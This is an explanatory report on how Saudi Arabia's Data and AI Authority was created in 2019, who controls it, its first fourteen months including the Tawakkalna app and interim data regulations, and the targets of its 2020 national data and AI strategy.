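# The Founding of Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority and Its National Strategy for Data and AI, 2019 to 2020

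## What did the royal order of August 2019 create, and who controls it?

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body responsible for data and artificial intelligence in Saudi Arabia. King Salman created it by royal order A/471 on 30 August 2019. In the same order, he founded two smaller bodies under SDAIA: the National Data Management Office (NDMO), which writes the rules for government data, and the National Center for AI (NCAI), which organises AI research and applications. He also transferred the National Information Center (NIC), the state's data centre, from the security services to SDAIA. In October 2020, SDAIA launched a national strategy with targets for 2030.

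Officials presented the new authority as part of Vision 2030, the government programme announced in 2016 to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil. King Salman and his son Mohammed bin Salman held the offices that matter for the authority's legal design. Salman was also prime minister, so he headed the Council of Ministers (the Cabinet) as well as the state. Mohammed had been crown prince since June 2017. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *H.E. the Minister of Commerce and Investment Conveys his Thanks and Appreciations* (2019), a notice from July of that year, lists him as deputy prime minister and minister of defence. He also had a large role in economic policy. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows him heading a May 2018 meeting of the economic council that oversees the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

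### Orders, decrees and resolutions

The founding text was a royal order, though English-language reports usually call it a "royal decree". The two differ in procedure. A royal order (*amr malaki*) is a command that the king issues in his own name, without needing anyone else's approval. Saudi kings have used royal orders to issue the Basic Law of Governance, the constitutional text of 1992, and to dismiss a deputy minister. A royal decree (*marsum malaki*) gives force to a law or treaty that the Cabinet has already approved, usually after the Shura Council, an appointed consultative assembly, has considered it. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2021 was issued by royal decree, numbered M/19 in the National Society for Human Rights' printed edition of the law, *نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2025). A Council of Ministers resolution is the Cabinet's own decision and often contains the detailed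 rules for an agency. The General Authority for Statistics, for example, works under a regulation that the Cabinet issued as Resolution 11.

In Arabic, royal orders and decrees can be told apart by their numbers, which include the first letter of *amr* (order) or *marsum* (decree). Reporters that day were less careful about the distinction. *King Salman issues these royal decrees* (2019), from the Saudi financial news site Argaam, reports that the king issued most of the day's texts "during a cabinet session". That is hard to reconcile with A/471, in which Salman gives the command in his own name and cites no Cabinet decision on a new authority.

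### The five clauses of A/471

Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), a Saudi website's collection of that day's texts in rough English, contains the whole order, which has a preamble and five clauses. In the preamble, the king lists the laws and decisions he has reviewed, including a July 2017 order (A/293) and a 2018 Cabinet resolution about the NIC (number 495).

Clause one of the royal order establishes the authority as "directly linked to the Prime Minister", with no other minister between them. The deputy prime minister chairs its board of directors, and the prime minister appoints the other members by order. The communications minister received only a seat on the board, although the communications ministry might have seemed the natural place for such a body.

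Clause two, a single sentence, founds the NCAI and the NDMO and attaches them to the authority. It does not describe the purpose of either body.

Clause three moves the NIC under the authority at once, but the centre continues to exercise all its existing powers, tasks and responsibilities until the authority and the two new bodies have completed the legal steps they need to exercise their own. The king thus avoided a gap in which a working data centre had lost its legal powers and the authority had not yet acquired any. The wording also suggests that he expected some of the NIC's powers to move elsewhere in the new structure, though he did not specify which.

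In clause four he gives the Cabinet's legal drafting office, the Bureau of Experts, ninety days, until 28 November 2019, to prepare "the necessary organizational arrangements". The Bureau had to do this with the NIC, the oldest part of the new structure, so the NIC helped to draft the rules for the whole structure. Clause five is the routine instruction to pass the order on for implementation.

The order does not define data or AI, and it provides no budget, staff or power to compel anyone. Royal orders were not always this brief. In A/472, issued the same day, the king split industry and mineral resources from the energy ministry and told the Bureau of Experts to arrange the transfer of employees, property and funds and to review every law that the change affected. For SDAIA, he left nearly everything to the later arrangements.

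We have to infer the contents of those arrangements from how the authority now describes its remit. In its framework of professional standards, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, SDAIA describes itself as the competent body for data and AI, including "big data", and as the national reference for organising, developing and handling them. It also claims what the English version on Tomorrow.City renders as "original competence" in operation, research and innovation, which presumably means a power it holds in its own right and not by delegation from a ministry. The framework cites A/471 for the authority's creation, but A/471 contains no such remit. The wording must come from a later instrument, most likely the one that the Bureau of Experts had to draft. Either the Cabinet or the king could have issued it, since Saudi agencies get their statutes both ways. The Cabinet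 issued the statistics authority's statute, and the king issued the National Cybersecurity Authority's, *تنظيم الهيئة الوطنية للأمن السيبراني*, as a royal order in 2017.

### The reasons the government gave

The king's stated reason for issuing A/471 is that the public interest required it. He gave a fuller explanation for turning Riyadh's development authority into a royal commission the same day, in a sentence about the capital's standing and his hopes for it.

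The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Sawaha, made a fuller case for the new AI centre, tying it to the objectives of Vision 2030 (Arab News, 2019). He predicted that AI would raise productivity, improve decisions across all sectors, make services to citizens more innovative, and open opportunities for entrepreneurs and young people. He also said the centre proved the kingdom's determination to build a future on AI.

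These reasons for wanting AI would support a research institute or a fund for start-ups about equally well. They do not explain why the new body needed the state's main data centre or why it should answer directly to the prime minister. A 2025 article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *المملكة تواكب خطى المستقبل بـ «الرقمنة»*, comes closer to explaining this. It describes an authority with its own legal personality that sets the direction for data and AI, supervises progress through data governance, and supplies the state with data and forecasting, which would make the data centre essential. But the article was published six years later, when the authority had already grown into the role, so it is weak evidence of what the king intended in 2019.

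### Order 74167 and the board

Order A/471 created the authority and fixed who chairs it. A separate order of the same day, number 74167, appointed the other board members, the first use of the prime minister's power to choose them. A prime minister can therefore change the membership without changing the founding order. The king handled the Riyadh commission in the same way, creating it with A/470 and appointing its board with order 74166. Order 74167 is easy to mistake for the authority's founding order. Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) opens with the founding and then gives 74167 as its only order number.

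Under 74167 eight office-holders sat on SDAIA's board beneath the crown prince:

- the minister of interior
- the national security adviser
- the minister of commerce and investment
- the minister of finance
- the minister of communications and information technology
- the minister of economy and planning
- the head of General Intelligence
- the head of State Security

Half of these are security offices, and the chairman was minister of defence. On the same day, the king set up a larger board for the Riyadh commission under the same chairman, and the interior minister was its only member from a security department. Security chiefs did not automatically sit on every new royal body, so their four seats at SDAIA look deliberate.

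State Security and the Interior Ministry may have kept a say in running the NIC because the Interior Ministry built it and State Security had it until that day. But neither the national security adviser nor the head of General Intelligence had ever been responsible for the centre, so their inclusion suggests that the king regarded national data as a security matter as well as an economic one.

The board had no seat for health, education or justice, and none for anyone outside government. A seat does not give its holder a right of access to anyone's records, which matters for the debate over privacy, though the security agencies may well have had such access for decades through the NIC. The list of titles does not show how often the board meets or whether the finance minister ever prevails over the intelligence chief.

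### Who controls the authority now

In 2019 the king, as prime minister, and the crown prince, as chairman, controlled SDAIA. Both appear under those titles at the front of SDAIA's October 2020 strategy document, *الاستراتيجية الوطنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*.

In September 2022 the king made the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, prime minister by royal order, as a notice from the food and drug regulator SFDA confirms. He remained chairman of SDAIA's board, and Okaz gives him both titles in its report on the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of AI. Clause one of A/471 reserves the chair for the deputy prime minister, so either the clause has changed or he has kept the chair without holding the office it requires. In either case, as chairman he now reports to himself as prime minister. Nothing suggests that this will change soon. In August 2026 the king reconstituted the Cabinet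 under the crown prince for the four-year term that Saudi law prescribes and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

The king still appoints senior staff. Arab News reported that in May 2024 he issued royal orders appointing Sami bin Abdullah Muqeem as a vice president of SDAIA and Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi as the new head of the NDMO. Saudipedia's encyclopaedia entry *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) describes the authority as "an independent governmental entity". SDAIA is independent of the ministries, but not of the king and the crown prince, who between them choose its board and senior officials.

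### Where the National Information Center came from

The NIC is forty years older than the authority above it. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's NIC obtains star certification in cloud computing* (2019), it began in 1979 as the "Computer Center", set up to build an information system for the Interior Ministry. A year later it became the General Administration of Central Information, and in 1982 a government committee on administrative reform gave it its present name. Over time it began providing computing for other agencies as well as the ministry's departments.

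The NIC stayed with the Interior Ministry until 20 July 2017, when King Salman moved counterterrorism and domestic intelligence from the ministry to a new agency, the Presidency of State Security. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia forms new apparatus of state security* (2017) lists the NIC, the investigations directorate and the special security forces among the units that moved. The date matches that of order A/293, which the king cited two years later in A/471.

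Accounts of the motive differ. Arab News said that the fight against terrorism had overloaded the ministry and that its ordinary services, such as traffic and passports, had suffered. *New agency to oversee state security including terrorism and terrorism financing*, published by the Middle East business publication MEED, linked the change to the succession. A month earlier, the king had removed Mohammed bin Nayef, who was both crown prince and interior minister, in favour of his own son. MEED concluded that the new orders consolidated the king's control of the security services, though it added that the royal order credited Mohammed bin Nayef with first proposing the restructuring. Neither outlet gave a reason for moving the data centre in particular.

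The NIC was already only one step from the king before SDAIA existed, since State Security reported to the prime minister. The 2019 order moved the NIC from a security agency to a body chaired by the crown prince, in which four economic ministers also had a say, but brought it no closer to the king. Later summaries tend to obscure this change. Saudipedia's entry on SDAIA says the NIC came from the Interior Ministry and leaves out its years under State Security, although Saudi Gazette still placed it there in June 2019, ten weeks before the transfer.

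Cabinet Resolution 495 of May 2018 concerned the NIC, but it is uncertain exactly what it changed. The king cited it in two orders on 30 August 2019, A/471 and A/482, the second of which appointed the centre's director. The citation in A/482 suggests that the Cabinet may have used the resolution to settle the centre's organisation, or at least the director's post, after the move to State Security.

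The king appointed Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi as the NIC's new director at the "excellent rank", the top grade of the civil service below minister. Alghamdi later became president of SDAIA, and still held that post in 2026, when Okaz quoted him on the Cabinet's approval of a statute for an AI ethics centre in Riyadh. The two jobs are now separate, and Riyadh Daily's *NIC's Director, SDAIA* identifies Esam Alwagait as the head of the NIC. The date of Alghamdi's promotion is unclear, but it came after SDAIA's founding on 30 August, because none of that day's orders filled the presidency of SDAIA or the top post at the NCAI or the NDMO. SDAIA began with a board of senior officials and an NIC that kept all its existing powers, but the NCAI and the NDMO had not yet been set up in practice.

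## What did the authority do in its first fourteen months?

The National Data Management Office (NDMO) got its legal powers almost four months after the king founded it. On 24 December 2019 the Cabinet passed Resolution 292, which made the office responsible for writing policies, standards and controls for data and AI and for checking compliance with them. The resolution is the legal basis for the office's *National Data Governance Interim Regulations* (2020). The Cabinet acted less than a month after the ninety-day deadline in A/471, so the resolution probably contains the arrangements that the Bureau of Experts had to draft.

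### Who did what

The three bodies under SDAIA have distinct formal roles. The NIC hosts and analyses the government's data, the NDMO regulates, and the NCAI was to set up a centre of excellence for AI research with companies and universities, according to Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence (NSDAI)* (2020), a consultancy's briefing for businesses. But the NIC, the only one already running, did most of the work in the first fourteen months.

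SDAIA's boundaries with older agencies were less clear. The communications ministry's 2019 Cloud First Policy required agencies to keep their two most sensitive classes of data in the NIC's government cloud, but let them store the rest with private companies. In October 2020, SDAIA's strategy described the NIC as "hosting all government data". Albright Stonebridge Group noticed the contradiction and could not tell which the government meant. The answer would determine whether private cloud companies could compete for a large part of the Saudi public sector market.

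The telecoms regulator, the Communications and Information Technology Commission (CITC), had its own claim, having regulated cloud computing since early 2018. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) records that the communications minister chaired its board. The NDMO avoided a direct clash by leaving existing regulators in charge of their own sectors and supervising only organisations that had no regulator. Even so, Albright Stonebridge Group expected the NDMO's role to grow and predicted several months of confusion.

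Responsibilities were easier to divide with the National Cybersecurity Authority, because the NDMO left encryption and other security controls to it. SDAIA and the communications ministry shared a public role in AI policy. The communications minister and SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, were due to hold the closing press conference together at the July 2020 meeting of digital ministers from the G20 group of large economies, according to the G20 (2020) notice.

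### The figures from the March 2020 launch

SDAIA held its public launch on 4 March 2020 at the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh, under the theme "Data is the Oil of the 21st Century". Its press release the next day, *Data and AI to Add More Than USD 10 Billion* (2020), listed the achievements of its "first year of operations", although the authority was six months old.

SDAIA said the national data bank, a central store of data from across government, had consolidated "more than 80 government datasets", corresponding to 30% of government digital assets. The number of datasets doesn't show how much data the bank held, because a dataset can be anything from a short list to a register of the whole population. SDAIA did not define a digital asset. If each dataset counted as one asset, the whole government would have had only about 270, which seems too few, so the percentage probably measures something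 else.

That summer, Malin mistakenly wrote in *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved* that the bank held "more than 80 percent of government datasets". The figure is 80 datasets in both SDAIA's release and the version with amounts in riyals that Zawya carried.

SDAIA wrote that it was implementing the government cloud "with the aim" of merging 83 data centres belonging to more than 40 public bodies. That figure is the planned total and does not show how many centres SDAIA had already merged. SDAIA named the cloud Deem in October 2020, according to Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA launches official identity of governmental cloud* (2020).

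SDAIA's largest claim was that AI analysis had found opportunities for the government to save or raise over SAR 40 billion (about $10.7 billion). The release does not show that the government had obtained any of this money. The headline obscures this by saying that data and AI will "add" more than $10 billion to the economy. A budget saving does not necessarily add anything to the economy, because when the state stops paying a supplier, the supplier loses that income.

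The analysis came from Estishraf ("foresight"), the NIC's analytical unit, which uses the data bank to advise ministries. SDAIA and its officials have since given totals that are hard to reconcile:

- In ITU's *Estishraf* (2021), SDAIA's entry for a prize run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, the potential savings and revenue came to more than SAR 80 billion, from over 85 projects.
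- By May 2023 the figure was over SAR 50 billion, and Argaam's *SDAIA provides data analysis to 85 govt entities* (2023) reported it as revenue that SDAIA had "generated".
- An August 2026 entry in a policy database, OECD's *Estishraf* (2026), puts it at more than SAR 55 billion, again as "potential", from over 1,900 studies.

A running total of opportunities should not fall while the number of studies rises, so somebody must have changed what the figure counts. The SAR 40 billion is best treated as an internal estimate.

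Much of this work also predated SDAIA, which took over projects already under way and presented them as its own first results. The NIC started Estishraf in May 2018, when it still belonged to State Security, and the government cloud dates from a royal decree of September 2018, according to ITU's *Government Cloud "DEEM"* (2025).

### Tawakkalna and the pandemic

In early May 2020, while Saudi Arabia was under curfew, SDAIA released a first version of Tawakkalna, an app that issued permits to leave home. Eye of Riyadh published the announcement as *SDAIA launches Tawakkalna App to facilitate the issuance of movement permits* (2020). The first users were public and private sector employees, people with medical appointments and delivery workers. SDAIA planned to open the app later to everyone else, for needs such as buying food or dealing with an emergency. The app also showed current infection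 figures.

The NIC built Tawakkalna and the Ministry of Health approved it, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Tawakkalna, the Official App from SDAIA Now Available On HUAWEI AppGallery* (2020). Some accounts treat the app as the Health Ministry's own, including *Summary of the MoH mHealth Apps Used During COVID-19 in KSA*, which describes it as a GPS-based tracking app integrated with Absher, the Interior Ministry's online platform. Absher was already known as a way to control movement, and Human Rights Watch (2019) had documented how male guardians used it to stop women from travelling abroad.

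By then, digital rights groups had worked out the conditions a pandemic app should meet. *Data Protection And Privacy Laws In MENA* (2021), by the Lebanese digital rights organisation SMEX, lists the main ones: people should be free to refuse the app, it should use Bluetooth instead of GPS and keep data on the phone, a health authority should run it under independent oversight, and the government should set an end date in advance. SMEX applied these tests to four other Gulf states and not to Saudi Arabia, but Tawakkalna would have done badly on several of them. Permission to go out depended on the app, it reportedly used GPS, and it stayed in use after the emergency. By April 2022 SDAIA had added a second app, Tawakkalna Services, with more than 140 functions, including a wallet for identity documents, according to Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA launches 'Tawakkalna services' app to benefit people*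 (2022).

The harshest criticism at the time concerned a different app, the Health Ministry's Tetamman, which travellers returning from abroad had to pair with a bracelet during quarantine. Removing the bracelet could bring two years in prison and a fine of SAR 200,000. Access Now, an international digital rights group, called this disproportionate in *COVID-19 contact-tracing apps in MENA* and asked governments across the region to suspend such apps. The health minister, Tawfiq Al-Rabiah, defended the Saudi programme in August 2020, in remarks reported in Arab News' *The apps that helped keep Saudis safe from COVID-19*. He called technology the primary weapon against the virus and said existing digital services had played a fundamental role in managing the emergency.

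### The Interim Regulations

The NDMO's main product of the period was a set of rules for data across the country. The English text has the date 1 June 2020 and the Arabic word for "draft" on its cover. Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Publishes National Data Governance Interim Regulations* gives 28 September as the date of official approval and 20 October, the day before the summit, as the date of publication. The rules cover five subjects:

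- Classification. Public bodies must sort their data into top secret, secret, confidential and public. The default is openness in "development sectors" and top secret in political and security matters.
- Personal data. These rules bind companies as well as public bodies, including organisations abroad that handle the data of people living in the kingdom.
- Data sharing. An agency has thirty days to decide on a request for its data, whether it comes from another agency, a company or an individual.
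- Freedom of information. Anyone may ask for unprotected government information without giving a reason, but the protected categories include anything that may harm the kingdom's "policies" or "interests". Appeals go to an office inside the agency that refused.
- Open data. Agencies must publish suitable datasets free of charge on a national portal.

The NDMO's rules on consent are not quite consistent. In its list of individual rights, the NDMO forbids anyone to collect or process personal data without "express consent". Elsewhere it lets organisations rely on implied consent, such as a person's acceptance of terms and conditions, depending on the type of data and how they collect it. A company could therefore read the second rule as permission to collect or process data without express consent. Albright Stonebridge Group told its clients only about the stricter rule.

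Organisations must store and process personal data inside Saudi Arabia, a rule the NDMO justified as a way to preserve "digital national sovereignty". They may process it abroad only with written approval from their regulator, which coordinates with the NDMO. They must also report any personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, but the breach clause does not require them to tell the people whose data leaked.

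The rules were weakest on enforcement. Sector regulators were to monitor compliance with the personal data rules, and the NDMO was to cover any gaps, but it set no fines. For open data, the NDMO planned to start with education, move on to cooperation, and investigate only repeated or serious failures. Albright Stonebridge Group thought regulators would need several months before they could monitor businesses effectively.

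The exemptions matter more for the state's own conduct. A government agency that collects personal data for security purposes, or to enforce another law, does not have to inform people or get their consent. The same exemption covers any organisation whose processing is necessary to protect public health, which presumably included much of what Tawakkalna did. The data-sharing rules also do not apply to requests that agencies make for security or judicial purposes.

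### One authority as operator and regulator

Under the Interim Regulations, SDAIA oversees how agencies handle data and also runs services they use to publish and exchange it. The NIC runs the open data portal, and the NDMO checks whether agencies publish on it. The NDMO tells agencies to prefer approved networks when they exchange data, and it names the NIC's network as one example. If the NIC misused personal data, the NDMO would probably have to investigate, since the NIC has no obvious sector regulator. Both offices answer to the same president and board.

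The NDMO recognised this kind of problem inside other agencies and told them not to let the duties of classifying data, approving the classification and granting access overlap. It required no comparable separation between itself and the NIC. The arrangement has lasted, as SDAIA issues the detailed rules under the later Personal Data Protection Law, according to CMS's *New SDAIA rules and guidelines published as KSA's personal data protection framework*.

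The data authority faced some outside checks, since the cybersecurity authority set the security standards and sector regulators oversaw their own industries. But an existing Saudi regulator would not necessarily have been more independent. Freedom House found no public evidence of legal guarantees protecting the CITC from political interference.

Human rights organisations worry more about what the Saudi state does with information than about how its agencies are organised. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) scored the country 25 out of 100 for internet freedom and described "extensive censorship and surveillance systems". After Google announced in December 2020 that it would offer cloud services from Saudi Arabia, Amnesty International and 38 other groups and individuals called on it to stop (*Saudi Arabia*, 2021). Amnesty warned that the plan could give the authorities more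 access to data on peaceful activists. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the signatories demanded that Google first consult the people at risk and specify which government requests it would refuse. Google told Access Now that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment, but did not say what it had done as a result.

These criticisms concern Google and the Saudi state in general, and they do not show that anyone used SDAIA's data bank to track dissidents. But they are relevant to the data bank's rules, because storing data inside the kingdom makes it easier for Saudi agencies to obtain, and the security exemption removes the need for consent in the cases that activists fear most.

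Saudi officials reject the wider charge of repression. Adel al-Jubeir, minister of state for foreign affairs, told Reuters that the country's prisoners had committed crimes and that its courts had tried them and found them guilty, according to CTV News. His reply does not address how agencies obtain data.

The argument for centralisation is mainly practical. In ITU's *The National Data Bank (NDB) and Estishraf* (2024), SDAIA explains that most agencies had limited access to each other's data and struggled to find what they needed. According to the OECD entry, analysts can use the combined records to link education to later employment and wages, for example, and see which skills are missing. Combining the data also exposed problems with its quality, according to the same entry.

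Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA, EXPRO Save Over SR5 Billion through 'Deem' Government Cloud* reports that SDAIA and the state's spending-efficiency authority analysed more than 142 agencies from 2018 to 2023 and found that average annual costs fell from SAR 12 million to SAR 900,000. If those are costs per agency, the saving is about SAR 1.6 billion a year, which makes the reported total of over SAR 5 billion plausible.

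These are good reasons for a shared cloud and a common data bank, but much weaker reasons for putting the regulator in the same organization as the operator, because the NDMO could have written the same rules from outside SDAIA.

### The first Global AI Summit

Alghamdi, by then SDAIA's president, announced the summit in October 2019 and planned it for 30 and 31 March 2020 in Riyadh, according to Zawya. The pandemic forced SDAIA to postpone it to mid-September. SDAIA then moved it to 7 and 8 October, the dates reported in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to host global artificial intelligence summit in October* (2020), and finally held it online on 21 and 22 October.

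Saudi Arabia held the rotating presidency of the G20 that year, and SDAIA organised the summit with the G20 Saudi Secretariat. Sharma's *Global AI Summit to be held online due to Covid-19* lists four programme tracks, which dealt with the "new normal" of the pandemic, AI in government, the governance of AI, and where the technology was heading. SDAIA launched its national strategy on the opening day. In his opening speech, reported in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches strategy to become global AI leader* (2020), Alghamdi called for collaboration over competition and complained of "an overly negative debate on the risks and dangers of AI". An NIC official put the online audience at over 12,000 and the number of speakers at more than 60.

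SDAIA signed memorandums of understanding with three technology companies. Alibaba Cloud was to help develop systems for Saudi cities in areas including transport, education, and "safety and security", according to MEED. Huawei agreed to help the NCAI train Saudi engineers and students and to work on Arabic-language AI. SDAIA wanted IBM's help with training and with applications in health and energy.

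The authority also reached agreements with the World Bank and the ITU. The World Bank agreement was meant to help developing countries, mainly in Africa, adopt AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's $20bn bid to lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2020). Under the ITU agreement, Saudi Arabia would support ITU projects on AI for development, possibly including a framework for judging how ready countries are to use AI.

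These memorandums were statements of intent. Mishari Almishari, the NIC's deputy director, said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (2020) that the parties needed "clear work procedures" before they could reach agreements. The ITU idea eventually led to an AI readiness framework. The communications minister said at the G20 summit in Brazil in November 2024 that Saudi Arabia had launched it with the ITU.

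## What does the National Strategy for Data and AI commit the country to?

Abdullah Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, announced on 9 August 2020 that King Salman had approved a national strategy for data and AI. According to Argaam's *King Salman approves policy on data, artificial intelligence* (2020), the strategy would have a key role in achieving 66 Vision 2030 goals that relate "directly or indirectly" to data and AI. That count is hard to check because better data could indirectly help with almost any public goal. SDAIA did not list the 66 goals or repeat the number when it published the strategy in October.

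Later accounts gave the number 66 a different meaning. *Saudi Arabia's king approves national artificial intelligence strategy* (Stone, 2020) reported that SDAIA itself would work towards 66 goals, all of them about AI and data. Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* also counts these goals among the strategy's own objectives, but the published strategy has nine targets.

Global Government Forum's *Saudi Arabia signs off on Artificial Intelligence policy* (2020) gave a more ambitious figure, an expected SAR 500 billion ($133 billion) added to GDP by 2030. SDAIA left that figure out of the published strategy too. It may come from the consultancy PwC, which estimated in 2017 that AI could add $135 billion to the Saudi economy by 2030, as Malin noted when the king approved the strategy. That estimate predates SDAIA by two years, so it cannot measure what the strategy would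 add.

SDAIA released its *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) at the Global AI Summit on 21 October. The stated vision of this 32-page "strategy narrative" is a country that puts the best data and AI technology into practice. SDAIA introduces the targets as "key highlights from the strategy", which suggests that the king approved a longer text that the government has not published. The published version is a statement of intent that describes what "we aim to achieve" and places no legal duty on ministries or companies.

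### Objectives, sectors and timetable

SDAIA set six objectives and divided the work into fifteen "initiative streams":

- Ambition. Saudi Arabia should become a global hub for data and AI, through a single stream of international events and partnerships.
- Skills. The country should produce its own talent, with separate streams for basic literacy, specialists and experts.
- Policies and regulations. The three streams are a regulatory framework, incentives for companies and incentives for foreign talent.
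- Investment. SDAIA planned investment funds and a support programme for investors.
- Research and innovation. One stream is for universities and research centres, the other for test beds in new cities.
- Ecosystem. Four streams should speed up the use of AI: sector plans, shared AI platforms, smart cities, and chief data officers in government agencies.

SDAIA also chose five sectors in which to promote AI first. In education it wanted to match teaching to the labour market, and in government to make the public sector more efficient. In healthcare it hoped to widen access and improve prevention, and in energy to raise capacity and efficiency. In transport it wanted to build a regional hub and make city traffic safer. Each sector would get its own plan, which Albright Stonebridge Group expected to contain more concrete initiatives and rules. The firm advised companies to talk to the government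 before it released the plans.

The long-term ambition has three stages. Until 2025, data and AI would serve the most urgent needs of Vision 2030. By 2030, the country would lay the foundations for an advantage in a few specialised fields, which SDAIA does not name. It would become one of the leading economies that use and export data and AI only after 2030, and SDAIA expected to write a new strategy for that stage. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, gives an earlier date, saying Saudi Arabia would become one of the leading AI economies "by 2030".

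Except for open data, SDAIA scheduled work only through 2025, although the strategy's targets fall due in 2030. It set aside 2020 for writing the strategy, 2021 for testing initiatives, 2022 and 2023 for starting more of them, and 2024 and 2025 for carrying them out nationwide. It published no interim targets, so nobody outside the government could tell in 2025 whether the country was on track to meet the 2030 targets.

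### The nine targets

| Target for 2030 | What SDAIA left open |
|---|---|
| About 40% of the total workforce trained in basic data and AI literacy | The starting figure, the standard for "basic", and whether foreign workers count |
| About 15,000 local data and AI specialists in the workforce | The starting figure and the qualifications required |
| About 5,000 data and AI experts | The starting figure, and whether experts must be Saudi |
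| About SAR 30 billion ($8 billion) of cumulative foreign direct investment | The start date, and what counts as an investment in data and AI |
| About SAR 45 billion ($12 billion) of cumulative local investment | The same points, and the split between public and private money |
| About 300 data and AI start-ups | The starting figure, the definition of a start-up, and whether closed ones count |
| A place in the top 10 of the "open data index" | Which index, and the starting rank |
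| A place in the top 20 for peer-reviewed data and AI publications | The database, the starting rank, and whether quantity or citations decide it |
| "High maturity" of legislation | Any scale or test |

The headline figures from the launch are sums of these targets. Alghamdi's figure of 20,000 specialists and experts combines the targets of 15,000 and 5,000. His $20 billion figure combines SAR 30 billion and SAR 45 billion. The total, SAR 75 billion, equals $20 billion at the fixed rate of SAR 3.75 to the dollar.

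Adding the experts and specialists together may count some people twice. SDAIA defines experts as "specialists committed to innovation activities", and specialists as graduates in the field who could support its development. By those definitions, most experts would also be specialists, so the true total could be nearer 15,000. Alghamdi evidently treated the two groups as separate.

He also changed what the target measures. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia aims to rank among top 15 nations in AI* (2020) quotes him as saying, "We will train 20,000 specialists and experts." In the English strategy, SDAIA uses "trained" only for the 40% literacy target and wants its specialists "in workforce". Someone who passes a course and never works with data would count towards Alghamdi's figure but not SDAIA's. An expert recruited from abroad could count towards the 5,000 without having trained in Saudi Arabia.

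Press reports made the target even vaguer. Al Amir's *Saudi Arabia launches national AI strategy* referred to training 20,000 "experts", four times the number in the strategy. Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* referred to "up to 20,000" specialists, which makes 20,000 a maximum rather than a goal.

Even the two official versions differ. In the Arabic text, SDAIA omits the word "local" from the target for specialists, though it describes the matching initiative as one for national talent. In the same text, SDAIA promises "major progress" in legislation instead of "high maturity". Major progress is easier to achieve, since a country that starts with few data laws can make it and still have an immature system.

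The $20 billion investment target includes government money, as Albright Stonebridge Group pointed out at the time, although Alghamdi spoke of attracting it, which sounds like persuading outsiders to invest. Local investment makes up 60% of the total, and SDAIA set no minimum for the private share, so the state could meet that part of the target entirely from its own funds. That money might still pay for useful data centres and companies, but it would be poor evidence that private investors had confidence in Saudi AI.

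### The "top 15" goal

The best-known goal, a place among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, is not on the published list. Alghamdi announced it at the summit, according to *MBS calls on all dreamers to join KSA to shape the future* (Alyusuf, 2020). In a summary of SDAIA's launch statement, *$20 billion investment target set for Saudi national AI strategy* (Malin, 2020) lists the goal under "Ambition", the one objective with no obvious target in the strategy itself. SDAIA may therefore have had the goal in its fuller plans and left it out of the public text.

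SDAIA did not name the ranking it had in mind. One candidate is the index of governments' readiness for AI published by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national*, a comparison of Arab AI strategies, gives the Saudi rank as 78th in 2019 and 38th in 2020. The country would have had to climb another 23 places over the next ten years. It rose 40 places from 2019 to 2020, but Bahrain and Egypt each rose by more than 50, so Oxford Insights had probably changed its method, and the 2019 rank is a poor baseline. The United Arab Emirates, the highest-ranked Arab country in 2020, was 16th.

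Rankings are awkward targets because they also depend on how other countries perform. Saudi agencies could publish far more data and still miss the top 10 if others improved faster. Alghamdi seemed uneasy about this kind of rivalry. According to Arab News, he used his speech to regret the "fierce competition between nations to claim global leadership" in AI, although three of the goals he was announcing were positions in international rankings.

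### How SDAIA planned to reach the targets

SDAIA expected a shortage of skilled people, since governments and companies everywhere were competing for the same data scientists and programmers. It planned data and AI courses from kindergarten to university, scholarships for some students who went on to specialise, and a certification programme for professionals. Selected private schools already taught AI, and the communications ministry had introduced machine-learning programmes meant for the school curriculum. SDAIA also wanted incentives to keep trained Saudis in the country and "attractive & welcoming immigration policies" for foreigners. The Arabic version adds that SDAIA would make foreign specialists easier to hire.

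These plans suit the targets for specialists and experts better than the target for 40% of the workforce. Most people who would be working in 2030 had already left school by 2020, and professional certificates attract people who are already interested. SDAIA promised to "instill" basic skills in the workforce but did not explain who would teach millions of people or whether employers would have to take part.

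The main instrument for investment was to be a fund. According to the Arabic description, it would help to reduce investors' risk or support their revenues, so the state would bear part of the cost if a project did badly. In the English description, the fund encourages investment by "reducing the risk of subsidizing returns", which makes little sense. SDAIA did not say how large the fund would be. It also planned incentives for foreign companies, partly so that they would pass on knowledge to Saudi firms, and a service to help investors screen projects and write business plans. Start-ups would get credit, training and access to AI platforms that SDAIA hoped to offer with large technology companies.

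SDAIA wanted cooperation with universities at home and abroad to produce more and better research papers. Its more distinctive idea was to use new cities as test beds. The best known is NEOM, a $500 billion project that the crown prince announced in 2017 for a site of 26,000 square kilometres. Researchers would work in specialised clusters there and try out new applications, algorithms and even regulations. Engineers can install sensors and networks from the start in a city under construction. But the approach made part of the AI strategy depend on construction projects that SDAIA did not control.

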